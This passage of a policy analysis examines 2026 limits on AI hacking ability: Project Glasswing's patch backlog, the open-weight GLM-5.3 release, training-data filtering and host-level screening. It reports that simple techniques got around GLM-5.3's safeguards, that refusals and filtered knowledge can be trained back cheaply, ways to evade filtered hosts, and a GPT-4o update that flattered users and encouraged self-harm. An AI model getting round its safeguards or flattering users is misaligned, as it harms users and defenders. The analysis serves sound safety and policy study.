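| September | Access to Astra's strongest cyber tools | Tightened | Astra reached the Critical level | No |
| September | Fable 5.1's limits on finding vulnerabilities | Loosened | Customer feedback | No |
| September | Fable 5.1's defences against copying | Tightened | Others could release copied abilities without safeguards | Indirectly |
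| October | Anthropic's cyber limits for verified customers | Loosened | Fewer interruptions to security work | No |
| November | General release of Anthropic's new frontier models | Paused | Filters against misuse must improve first | No |

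## What does a limit achieve if it holds for only a few months?

A limit that holds for only a few months can still prevent harm if defenders use the time to fix the flaws that attackers would exploit. The main test so far is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected defenders a powerful hacking model in April 2026. They found software flaws far faster than anyone could fix them. An open-weight model with similar abilities came out in late August, and soon afterwards Anthropic's public records showed fixes for only about 200 of some 2,500 flaws it had reported to open-source projects.

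### Adaptation buffers

The case for temporary limits owes much to Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board. She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first demonstration of an AI ability and wide access to it (The Cognitive Revolution, *Helen Toner*). In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner (2025) argues that society should make the most of this time to prepare. She calls this a "more realistic and less authoritarian strategy" than trying to stop dangerous abilities from spreading, which some people in AI safety favor because advanced AI could help terrorists hack critical infrastructure or make biological weapons.

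Suppose a closed developer builds a model in April that an open-weight developer will match in August. If the closed developer sells the model to everyone, attackers and defenders get it on the same day. If it gives only trusted defenders access, they get a four-month head start. The flaws they repair in that time stay repaired after the limit stops working in August.

Some opponents of limits want the same repairs. A column in Lawfare called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to tighten cybersecurity instead. Toner's approach also assumes the ability will spread. The two sides disagree about whether a few months' delay gives defenders enough time to justify the limits.

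### What Project Glasswing found

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but withheld it from general sale. About 50 partner organisations got access through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in important software by 22 May. Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reported that Anthropic later gave access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water and health care.

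Anthropic also used the model to scan open-source programs, which many companies build into their own products. The scan found 23,019 possible flaws, which people still had to check. The model estimated that 6,202 of them were high or critical in severity, according to figures quoted in *Project Glasswing*, a summary by skybrian (2026).

The partners' head start over attackers depended partly on OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.5, which also dates from April. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped* (2026) notes that GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests.

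### How many flaws did anyone fix?

Three counts show how repairs to open-source software progressed. The May figures come from Anthropic, through a press report reposted on longform.social. The June count comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, took the last count from Anthropic's public ledger five months into the project.

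| Count | Flaws reported to maintainers | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, high and critical severity only | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| June, all severities | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| September, all severities | about 2,550 | 202 | 8% |

VulnCheck also gives a much lower figure, 0.8%, which is the share of all findings that had been fixed. It is a poor measure of how fast maintainers work, because Anthropic had so far reported only about a tenth of the findings to them. But it does show how much work remained before maintainers could start fixing the rest.

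Maintainers seem to have fixed the most serious flaws first. If the May and June counts cover roughly the same period, about 75 of the 97 fixes were for serious flaws, and maintainers had fixed only about 2% of the other flaws. The head start therefore probably achieved more than the overall percentages suggest.

The backlog still grew between June and September, as maintainers received about 950 more reports and fixed about 105 flaws, or 35 a month. At that rate, they would need five years to fix the 2,096 flaws that the ledger listed as reported but not confirmed fixed, though some of those fixes may already have been made and not recorded.

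Large organisations can move much faster. Mozilla reported that Mythos had identified 271 bugs for Firefox 150, including 180 of high severity. In April, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources, more than twice as many as the open-source ledger showed after five months.

The ledger covers open-source software, so it doesn't include the flaws the partners repaired in their own products. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing details. He also rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. The later counts support his complaint about patching, at least for open-source programs.

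### Why repairs take longer than discoveries

After a possible flaw is found, someone has to confirm that it is real, check whether anyone else has reported it, work out how serious it is, write a repair that doesn't break anything, and release it. Users then have to install the update. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) argue in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* that AI has made the early steps easy and moved the bottleneck to the later ones.

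Their model divides the cost of a campaign into stages. Let *N* be the number of possible flaws an AI reports and *p* the share that turn out to be real. Let *G* be the total cost of generating the reports, *V* of checking them, *R* of preparing repairs, and *M* of the maintainers' own review and release work. The cost per flaw that maintainers accept is

(*G* + *V* + *R* + *M*) / (*N* × *p*)

Suppose an AI generates 1,000 flaw reports at $10 each, and a person who costs $100 an hour spends an hour checking each one. Suppose also that 200 of the flaws are real, and each needs four hours to prepare a repair and five hours of a maintainer's time, at the same hourly rate. The campaign then costs $290,000, or $1,450 per accepted flaw. If the AI's work were free, each accepted flaw would still cost $1,400.

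Now suppose 800 of every 1,000 reports from a better model describe real flaws. The cost per flaw falls to about $1,040, but the maintainers have 4,000 hours of work instead of 1,000. A more accurate model can therefore increase the backlog unless somebody pays for more maintainers or the AI also does some of their work.

Many open-source maintainers were already overloaded, partly by low-quality reports that others had generated with AI. Several told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Pesoli and colleagues note that funding and staff for open-source projects don't grow automatically with the number of reports. They expect good evidence, such as a test that reproduces the flaw, to help because people can then check each report faster.

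### When did the head start end?

In Anthropic's answer on 29 September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that Project Glasswing had given defenders an advantage over attackers without similar models, but that "those models have now arrived", meaning Zhipu's GLM-5.3. In simulated tests, they found that simple techniques usually got around GLM-5.3's safeguards, while the same attempts failed against Claude models with safeguards. They also acknowledged that GLM-5.3 could help defenders.

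GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. Blog Donweb's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in this conclusion. But part of the conclusion is awkward for Anthropic, which concedes that a rival took no more than half a year to match a model Anthropic had considered too dangerous to sell.

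CAISI's tests partly support Anthropic's account. In September, CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 above all other open-weight models, but that doesn't establish that it equals Mythos Preview. CAISI had already found, however, that GLM-5.2 matched the cyber ability of a closed model about four months older, so it is plausible that GLM-5.3, released in late August, matched Mythos Preview, which dates from April.

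The head start lasted longer for whole attacks. GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models in Irregular's tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

### A published fix can help attackers

In open-source software, anyone can read a fix as soon as the developer publishes it, often before users receive the update. This delay is called the patch gap. An attacker who studies the fix can work out what was wrong and attack users who don't have the fix yet. In April, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) predicted that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would increase over the following months.

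*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of this danger. The team gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each new version of Firefox came out. GLM-5.3 exploited all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours per attempt, and the fastest took 12.

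An attacker starting from nothing would have paid more, because Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early trials and building a realistic test environment. It spent about as much on Google's Chrome without success. But the researchers tried to imitate an unsophisticated hacker, and no provider's safeguards interrupted them. They reported a previously unknown flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in its 27 October release.

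Firefox and Chrome ship updates every week. If Mozilla publishes a repair six days before the next update and an attacker needs two days to exploit it, users are exposed for four days. Most software is updated less often, but even weekly updates may be too slow once attackers have a model like GLM-5.3. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep repairs private until they are ready to ship, and to shorten the wait between testing an update and releasing it.

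The advice matters for projects like Glasswing because attackers can learn from each published repair where to look for the flaw. Few attackers can take advantage of this if users install the repair during the head start, but users who haven't installed it by the end may be worse off than if nobody had found the flaw.

### The head start compared with repair times

The dates below show how discovery, repair and the spread of the ability overlapped in 2026.

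| Date | Days since announcement | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing |
| 22 May | 45 | Anthropic reports more than 10,000 serious flaws found |
| Early June | about 60 | Maintainers have fixed 97 reported open-source flaws |
| Late August | about 143 | Zhipu releases the weights of GLM-5.3 |
| Early September | about 150 | Maintainers have fixed 202 reported open-source flaws |
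| 29 September | 175 | Anthropic says that similar models have arrived |
| 26 October | 202 | Firefox releases the last of the six versions that GLM-5.3 could exploit |

The head start on building exploits therefore lasted about 143 days. Whether that is long enough depends on how long a repair takes from discovery to installation. Suppose checking a flaw takes two weeks, writing and reviewing the repair takes six, the next release is a week later, and users take four weeks to install it. That adds up to 91 days, so only flaws that defenders find in the first 52 days are fixed on users' systems by day 143. If defenders find flaws at a steady rate, that is 36% of those they find in the 143 days.

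Defenders could finish repairing 82 days' worth of discoveries instead of 52 if the head start lasted 30 days longer or if each repair took 30 days less. Faster repairs would also leave fewer known flaws open when the head start ended, 61 days' worth instead of 91, and would keep helping after attackers caught up. A developer that can't extend its lead can make it more useful by paying for maintainers, writing repairs along with its reports, and reporting the most dangerous flaws first.

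By the same calculation, if the head start shrank by 30%, from 143 days to 100, the time in which defenders could find a flaw and still repair it would fall from 52 days to 9. According to The Decoder, AISI has warned that the shrinking lag leaves defenders less time to prepare.

Repairs also prevent only some attacks. Pesoli and colleagues cite two sets of investigations, in which attackers got in by exploiting a flaw in 20% and 33% of breaches. Many of the other attackers used stolen passwords or deceptive emails. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, and that private AI agents at the level of GLM-5.2 could help with many tasks at once. If so, restricting the model that is best at building exploits would leave much of the danger in place.

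No wave of attacks had followed GLM-5.3's release by early October. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, found no serious attack publicly attributed to the model more than a month after its weights came out, according to Blog Donweb. This could mean defenders had fixed enough security flaws, attackers need longer to adopt a new tool, or the danger was smaller than Anthropic thought. Investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence for any of these explanations.

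### The defenders who were left out

Project Glasswing began with about 50 partners, but most people who maintain small open-source programs or protect small companies had no access. Zhipu used this point to promote GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report that the company wanted open-source developers and smaller security teams to have advanced defensive tools too. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that, by Zhipu's own count, the model had found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, some of them about 40 years old.

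One reply is that small defenders benefit from a restricted model even if they can't use it. When a partner fixes a widely used open-source program, everyone who installs the update is safer. Admitting thousands of small teams in April would also have made it much easier for an attacker to steal an account or pose as a defender. A single leak could have ended the defenders' head start.

This reply works better for a small company than for an open-source maintainer, because the company mainly has to install updates, while the maintainer has to write them and received many reports of flaws that other people had found with the model. A better tool for finding flaws would have done little for maintainers who were asking Anthropic to slow down, so Zhipu's 2,436 findings may only add to their backlog. The model could have helped them check reports and write fixes, so a programme meant to get flaws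 fixed has good reason to admit maintainers early.

### Did the announcement encourage rivals?

A developer that announces a model is too dangerous to release also tells competitors that the ability exists and is worth having. Zhipu presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the restricted access that Mythos represented. If Anthropic's announcement prompted Zhipu to train GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks, it helped shorten the time the limit held.

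OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached similar scores in the same month, too soon to have been a response to the announcement. This is evidence that rivals didn't need the announcement to prompt them. Zhipu also had commercial reasons to make its models better at hacking, since security teams blocked by closed models were already turning to GLM-5.2. The announcement may still have led Zhipu to prioritize this work, but no public evidence shows how many weeks that saved.

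If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview secret, defenders outside the project would have had no warning to speed up their updates. Secrecy would also have been hard to maintain while Anthropic recruited dozens of partners and reported thousands of flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) reports that even Zhipu briefly took the same approach, testing GLM-5.3 with vetted security partners for two weeks before releasing the weights. Under the 91-day repair schedule above, two weeks would be just enough time to check a flaw.

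## Can the limits be extended to open-weight models?

Some limits can be extended to open-weight models, but they suit biology much better than hacking. A developer can leave texts about dangerous biology out of the training data so the model never learns what they contain. Hacking skill grows out of ordinary programming, and researchers have not shown that a developer can leave out hacking without also losing programming ability. Companies that host open-weight models could filter requests and check identities much as closed developers do, but their customers can switch hosts or rent chips and run the model themselves. The laws that cover open-weight developers mostly require safety plans and incident reports, and few affect what a model will do for its users.

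### Leaving dangerous texts out of the training data

A model that refuses to explain something dangerous usually still contains the information, and anyone with the weights can retrieve it by training the refusal away. Filtering the training data is meant to keep that information out of the model.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the method on models with 6.9 billion parameters. As a stand-in for truly dangerous material, they used scientific texts related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. They used a language model to draw up a list of telltale terms from 24,453 such texts, then searched all the training data for those terms. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept without further checks.

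The strictest version of the filter discarded every flagged document. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored those it classified as harmless, which cut the share removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5%. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The researchers then trained models from scratch, with and without the filter, and gave them a multiple-choice test of the removed knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on this test, when random guessing should score 25%. So the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a harder format in which the model never sees the possible answers side by side. The filtered models did about as well as guessing in that format, and they matched the unfiltered model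 on general knowledge and common sense.

Filtering also made the knowledge harder to restore, requiring more than ten times as much further training as defeating safeguards that developers add after the main training. O'Brien and colleagues say this is still not much computing in absolute terms. They expect suitable data to be the bigger obstacle, since the benchmark and data they used cost their creators over $200,000.

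The filter doesn't stop a model from using a dangerous text that somebody gives it. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. The researchers argue that a person who can find the passage with a search engine gains little from the model. That holds for single facts, but the argument is less reassuring if the hard part is combining many sources.

This weakness can be useful to a company that controls access to a model. The company could keep the sensitive texts in a separate database and connect the model to it only for biologists whose identity has been checked. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this for closed models, but a company hosting a filtered open-weight model could do the same.

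### What the follow-up studies found

Document filters miss dangerous passages in otherwise harmless texts. OpenAI's early model GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters.

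On medical text, the largest token-filtered model in the study did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about one 30th. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. Both kinds of filter became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging, although GLM-5.3 has over 400 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study.

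A test on protein language models was less encouraging. Biologists use these models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of text, to predict things like how a mutation will affect a protein. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, left viral proteins out of the training data. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

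But restoring the lost ability cost at most about $80 in computing time, even for the largest model. The missing sequences come from a public database, so the shortage of data that O'Brien and colleagues rely on doesn't exist here. How long a filter remains effective seems to depend more on how easily people can find the removed material than on the filter itself.

Results also vary between developers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite a study that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They add that developers often don't say how much data they removed, so their filters are hard to compare.

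For biology, then, filtering makes misuse harder but doesn't stop a well-equipped group. The developer also loses little business. A customer who wants a model to summarise contracts doesn't need it to know virology, and only professional biologists would have a reason to choose another model.

### Why filtering suits hacking less well

O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but poorly for general tendencies, such as a readiness to write insults. The skills needed to write an exploit aren't confined to a small set of documents either. The model has to read code, work out what the program will do with unexpected input, and keep correcting its attempts until one succeeds. Programmers do the same when they look for ordinary bugs.

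Removing hacking tutorials would therefore leave most of the skill in place, and removing the code would ruin the product. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) uses coding as its example of this conflict between safety and usefulness. *CyberDualEval* (2026) points out that the same request for code that demonstrates a flaw can serve a tester or an attacker, so even a perfect reader couldn't sort all the material. Casper and colleagues list as unsolved whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defence.

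Another difficulty is that filtering the documents used to train the base model could not have prevented GLM-5.3's gains in building exploits. According to Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from later training in which the model practised tasks. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from GLM-5.2's 24.4%. On ExploitGym, another test of building exploits, it completed 105 tasks in two hours, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2.

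Zhipu could have left hacking out of the practice tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws, and that the model's ability to exploit them then grew more than the company intended. Without those rewards, that ability would probably have grown more slowly, though practice at ordinary programming might still have produced some of it. But Zhipu was selling the model partly as a tool for defenders, who need it to find flaws.

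### Zhipu's staged release

Zhipu did limit GLM-5.3 in another way, by delaying publication of the weights for two weeks. Vetted security partners got the model first, then customers of Zhipu's paid service, and then everyone else when the weights came out on 28 August. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, as saying he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds.

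The company also announced safeguards much like those on closed models. Most of them belong to Zhipu's service and not to the weights.

| Safeguard | On Zhipu's own service | In a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of risky requests | Active | Missing unless the user adds it |
| Monitoring of the model's work | Active | Missing unless the user adds it |
| Trusted access for the most sensitive cyber functions | Active | No effect |
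| Training to reject malicious tasks | Active | Present until someone removes it |

According to Axios, Zhipu acknowledged that it would have no control over how people changed or used the published model. By 6 September the model's Hugging Face page showed 410,074 downloads, a count that can include repeated and automated ones. The page also listed 40 modified versions, nearly all compressed to run on smaller machines.

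If Zhipu had discovered a serious problem that day, it couldn't have recalled those copies. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI releases. When an update made GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It can't do that for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over 3 million times a month.

In November, Zhipu and Concordia AI published general rules for deciding whether to release a model's weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer can't add controls after release. Under the framework, developers should judge a model by what a well-equipped group could turn it into rather than by how it behaves on release day. They can publish the weights if the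 risk is broadly acceptable even after such changes. They should stage or restrict the release if the risk is tolerable only with safeguards, and suspend it if the risk is unacceptable.

The difficulty is the middle category. Staged release and supervised access reduce the risk only until the developer publishes the weights, and Tse and colleagues acknowledge that safety training is then the only protection left. After publication, the benefit of a delay depends mostly on the work people did during it. Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as a good example, but the model was as dangerous on the day Zhipu published it as it had been two weeks earlier, apart from whatever the partners had repaired and Zhipu had added to its refusals.

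A longer delay would have helped defenders more, but Zhipu has competitors too. Taboga found that Zhipu's shares fell 35% within two days in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, although other news also moved the market that week. GLM-5.3 matched Kimi K3 a month later. If Zhipu had withheld the weights for three months, customers who wanted to run the best open-weight model themselves would have had time to choose another. The competitive argument about closed developers therefore also applies to open-weight developers. Zhipu reduced this problem by selling access before it published the weights, and any developer that also hosts its models can do the same.

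### Why most customers need a host

The best open-weight models are too large for ordinary computers. The table assumes one byte of memory per parameter, which is a common format. The last column shows how many Nvidia H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, are needed just to hold the weights. Running a model takes more memory than that.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | H200 chips |
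|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 320 GB | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 753 GB | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 20 |

Users can compress a model by storing each parameter less precisely, which somewhat reduces its quality. The German site KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* puts the minimum size for that model at 217 gigabytes, or a little over two bits per parameter. That is still several times the memory of a good laptop.

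Most customers therefore buy access from a host, which receives every request just as a closed developer does. The host could run classifiers, check who its customers are, keep records and close accounts. Some attackers would face these checks. For instance, the Russian military hackers who used Qwen to generate commands for their malware reached it through Hugging Face's online service.

Large hosts already have usage policies. Amazon's acceptable use policy, for example, bars customers from using its cloud to violate the security of other people's systems. There is much less public evidence about enforcement. The detailed accounts of attackers in 2025 and 2026 came mainly from Anthropic and Google and were about their own products.

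Smaller hosts may see a model's hacking ability as a selling point. Featherless, an independent host, sells GLM-5.3 at Zhipu's price. Its product page, *GLM-5.3*, describes the model as "excelling in vulnerability discovery and exploitation tasks".

### What would make hosts filter?

A host that filters an open-weight model without being required to is at greater risk of losing customers than a closed developer, because its competitors sell exactly the same model. If the filter wrongly blocks a customer's request, the customer can switch to another host and lose nothing.

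Filtering also costs a host more relative to its price. In the earlier estimate, a classifier that costs 10 cents per million tokens adds about 1% to the price of new input to Claude Fable 5.2, but it would add 7% for GLM-5.3. The cheapest hosts of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash charge just under 2 cents per million input tokens, so the same classifier would make their input about six times as expensive. They could reduce the cost with a two-stage filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance*. If a simple word search cleared 92% of the text, the classifier would add less than a cent per million tokens, though attackers could try to avoid the listed words.

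A developer can use its licence to make hosts act together. Zhipu took a small step towards this with GLM-5.3. Any company may run, modify and sell the model, but 凤凰网's *GLM-5.3* reports that Zhipu requires a security review only for organisations that earn more than $10 billion a year and want to offer the model to others as a service. *GLM-5.3* on the Italian site noze.it adds that Zhipu decides what the review covers, and that companies are exempt if they only build the model into their own products or pass requests on to another host.

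If the clause is meant to prevent misuse, it covers the wrong companies. Amazon and Microsoft have large security departments and are likely to screen customers more carefully than a small host, which needs no review. Since Zhipu also sells access to GLM-5.3, the clause may protect its business from the big cloud companies. Zhipu released the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence with no such condition.

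Zhipu could have written a clause that required every host to screen requests for exploits and verify customers who need them. Enforcing it would mean finding hosts that ignore it and suing them, perhaps in another country. A government could support such a rule more effectively. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) recommends that the US Commerce Department set security-testing practices for cloud companies that run models from untrusted developers. Remler, who works at a Washington think tank, is mainly worried about hidden flaws and Chinese state influence in the models. Testing a model is different from screening its users, but a host that has to test models would find it easier to start screening users.

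### Ways around a filtered host

Someone refused by one host can look for another, perhaps in a country that doesn't require filters, or rent chips and run the model themselves. At the $2 to $4 per chip-hour mentioned earlier, an eight-chip server that can run GLM-5.3 costs $16 to $32 an hour. Kimi K3 needs three such servers, which cost $48 to $96 an hour. The company that rents out the servers can check the customer's identity, but it doesn't normally see what the customer asks the model, and a customer using a stolen cloud account can get around the identity check.

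Users can also avoid the limits by choosing smaller models, many of which run on a single chip or a good desktop computer, where nobody can screen what they do. Smaller models are weaker, so they would be less useful to an attacker who needs help with a long operation, but this protection shrinks as they improve.

Filters at hosts would therefore mostly stop people who don't want to run a model themselves, but that can still matter. In the earlier example, a limit on a closed model stopped 40 of 100 people who intended harm, while the other 60 moved to an equally capable open-weight model. If filters at the main hosts then stopped half of those 60, the two limits together would prevent 70% of the harm instead of 40%, provided all 100 people were equally dangerous. The real figure would probably be lower, because the 30 who remained would include the most capable groups.

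### What the laws require

Several laws apply to developers of open-weight models, but most let the developer decide what the model should refuse. The last row of the table is a proposal.

| Rule | Whom it reaches | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with the strictest duties for the most powerful models | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
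| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of very large models, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large developers earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Chinese rules on generative AI | Services offered to the public in China | Register and pass a security assessment |
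| Proposal by two US House committee chairs | Federal contractors and sensitive infrastructure | Stop using Chinese open-weight models |

The EU AI Act comes closest to regulating the models themselves. It exempts open-source models from some of the paperwork, unless they pose what the act calls systemic risk. The law presumes such a risk when training the model took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

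These thresholds are based on the amount of computation used to train a model, and an efficient model can be dangerous well below them. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per token for each parameter in use. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion parameters at a time, so Zhipu would have had to train it on about 42 trillion tokens to reach the European threshold, which is plausible for a model of this kind. Reaching the Californian threshold would have taken about 420 trillion tokens, which is very unlikely, although later training also counts toward the total. GLM-5.3 is probably outside SB 53 for that reason alone, even though in Zhipu's own tests it found software flaws about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. The European Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, so the EU's rule is harder to avoid.

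Revenue thresholds spare small companies the cost of compliance, but a small company can publish weights that do as much harm as a large one's. New York's fines may also do little to deter a developer in Beijing with no staff or property in the state.

Limits on open-weight models are hard to enforce after release in any jurisdiction. The EU can order a company to withdraw or recall a model, but a developer that has published the weights can take down only its own copy, not the copies others have downloaded. In June 2026 Anthropic could obey an American order within hours because every customer used the models through its service. Even if European customers lost access to an open-weight model, attackers elsewhere could still use it against them.

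### Do these rules remove the competition or move it abroad?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act do little to extend safety limits to open-weight models. A developer can comply with both by publishing an honest safety framework and reporting incidents, without making its models refuse any more requests. If anything, the laws burden large American developers more than small foreign ones, although the cost of writing reports is tiny compared with the large developers' revenue.

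Chinese rules could matter far more, because Zhipu, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba are based in China. According to Remler, developers must register public-facing AI products and pass a broadly defined security assessment before offering them. But the rules also require AI to reflect "socialist core values", and Remler regards the rules as a tool for political control rather than safety in the Western sense. They apply to services in China, so they do little to restrict what a foreign customer does with downloaded weights.

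China could extend the assessment to hacking ability and apply it before developers publish weights. That would slow the strongest current competitors of American closed models. Remler argues that the Chinese government wants its models to spread because they extend its influence, which is a reason to doubt it will do this. Zhipu's delay and its work with Concordia AI suggest that developers may take some steps without being told to. Even a strict Chinese rule would leave open-weight developers elsewhere, such as Nvidia and Amazon, free to offer models in place of the Chinese ones.

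American politicians have concentrated on who may use Chinese models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes a report published on 20 November by the Republican chairs of two House committees. The chairs call the spread of these models among American companies a security risk. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and they want the United States to develop more open models of its own.

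The bans would give closed developers some relief. A defence contractor that can't use GLM-5.3 has fewer alternatives when Claude refuses a request. But other American companies, customers abroad and anyone who intends harm could still use Chinese models. The bans also depend on where a model comes from, so they would bar a Chinese model with strong safeguards and allow an American one with none.

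The chairs' other recommendation could cancel out the relief. If better American open-weight models appear, customers who object to a closed model's limits will have an alternative without the political risk. For safety limits, a competitor's location matters less than whether its weights are public. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models themselves, which would address this competition directly.

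A rule in a single country mainly changes which developers and hosts customers use. To remove the competitive pressure altogether, the countries with the leading open-weight developers would have to agree on which abilities no open-weight model may have, and keep to the agreement even while each suspected the others of cheating.

### The case against restricting open weights

Critics of restrictions worry that they would leave advanced AI to a few companies. Open weights let new companies build products without paying for training, hospitals keep patient data on their own machines, and people adapt models to languages that the large developers neglect. Tse and colleagues describe these benefits at length. Zhipu helped write their framework, so that emphasis is to be expected, but most of the benefits are real. Competition between companies that host the models also keeps prices low.

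The usual answer is that restrictions can be narrow. Tse and colleagues recommend only light measures for models well behind the best closed ones and the most thorough testing for any that overtake them. This answer is convincing in biology, because a filtered model can still do nearly everything customers pay for. It is much weaker in cybersecurity. GLM-5.3 was among the best open-weight models for both programming and hacking, so a rule that kept it off the market would also have taken away a good programming tool.

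Researchers also object, because they need the weights to study what happens inside a model or to test whether its safeguards survive further training, and a closed developer's service doesn't allow either. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the best available. A developer could instead give selected researchers supervised access, but it would then choose who checks its claims. Much of this work doesn't need the newest model, though. O'Brien and colleagues learned a good deal from models far weaker than the leading ones, so a delay of a few months would slow the research without stopping it.

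People who defend computer systems have the strongest complaint about extending the limits to open-weight models. Hugging Face could analyse the attack on its systems because it had a model that no supplier could switch off or cause to refuse. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) proposes a compromise. Developers would test how well each model can hack and keep the most capable ones inside closed test environments, where those models would look for flaws in software before its release. Everyone could have separate models that detect attacks, find the cause of a flaw and repair it.

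Such a model would have been enough for Hugging Face, whose staff needed to analyze an attack, not launch one. It would be less useful to security testers, who are paid to break into systems. And a model that can explain exactly why a program is vulnerable can do part of an attacker's work, so anyone with its weights would have a head start in training it to do the rest. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) urges open-weight developers to build lasting safeguards into their models, but describes the methods as early-stage and technically demanding.

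Tse and colleagues add that publishing weights can also make society safer if defenders use the model faster than attackers do. That condition did not hold for open-source software in 2026, when maintainers were already falling behind on reported flaws. This is a reason to wait more than two weeks before publishing the weights of a model with new hacking abilities, so that maintainers and selected defenders can first use it to make repairs. But it does little to justify a permanent ban, which would deny defenders the model and protect them only until another developer published an equally capable one.

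## Which safeguards work whatever model is used?

A safeguard can work whatever model an attacker uses if it applies at a step the attacker can't skip and someone other than the model's developer controls that step. For example, a person who wants to build a virus from scratch needs DNA, and a fraudster needs an account to receive the money. The DNA supplier or bank can refuse them whether they used Claude, GLM-5.3 or no AI at all. Such safeguards don't depend on closed models staying ahead of open-weight ones, but they have gaps, and for some harms nobody controls a suitable step.

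### The argument for defences outside the model

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for such safeguards in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They argued mainly that whether a request is harmful depends on context the model often lacks. A fraudster might have a model collect facts from social media, pick out employees of a large company and write each of them a persuasive email. A marketing department might ask for much the same. Only the fraudster's own software combines the steps into an attack, so the model could not refuse them without becoming useless for marketing.

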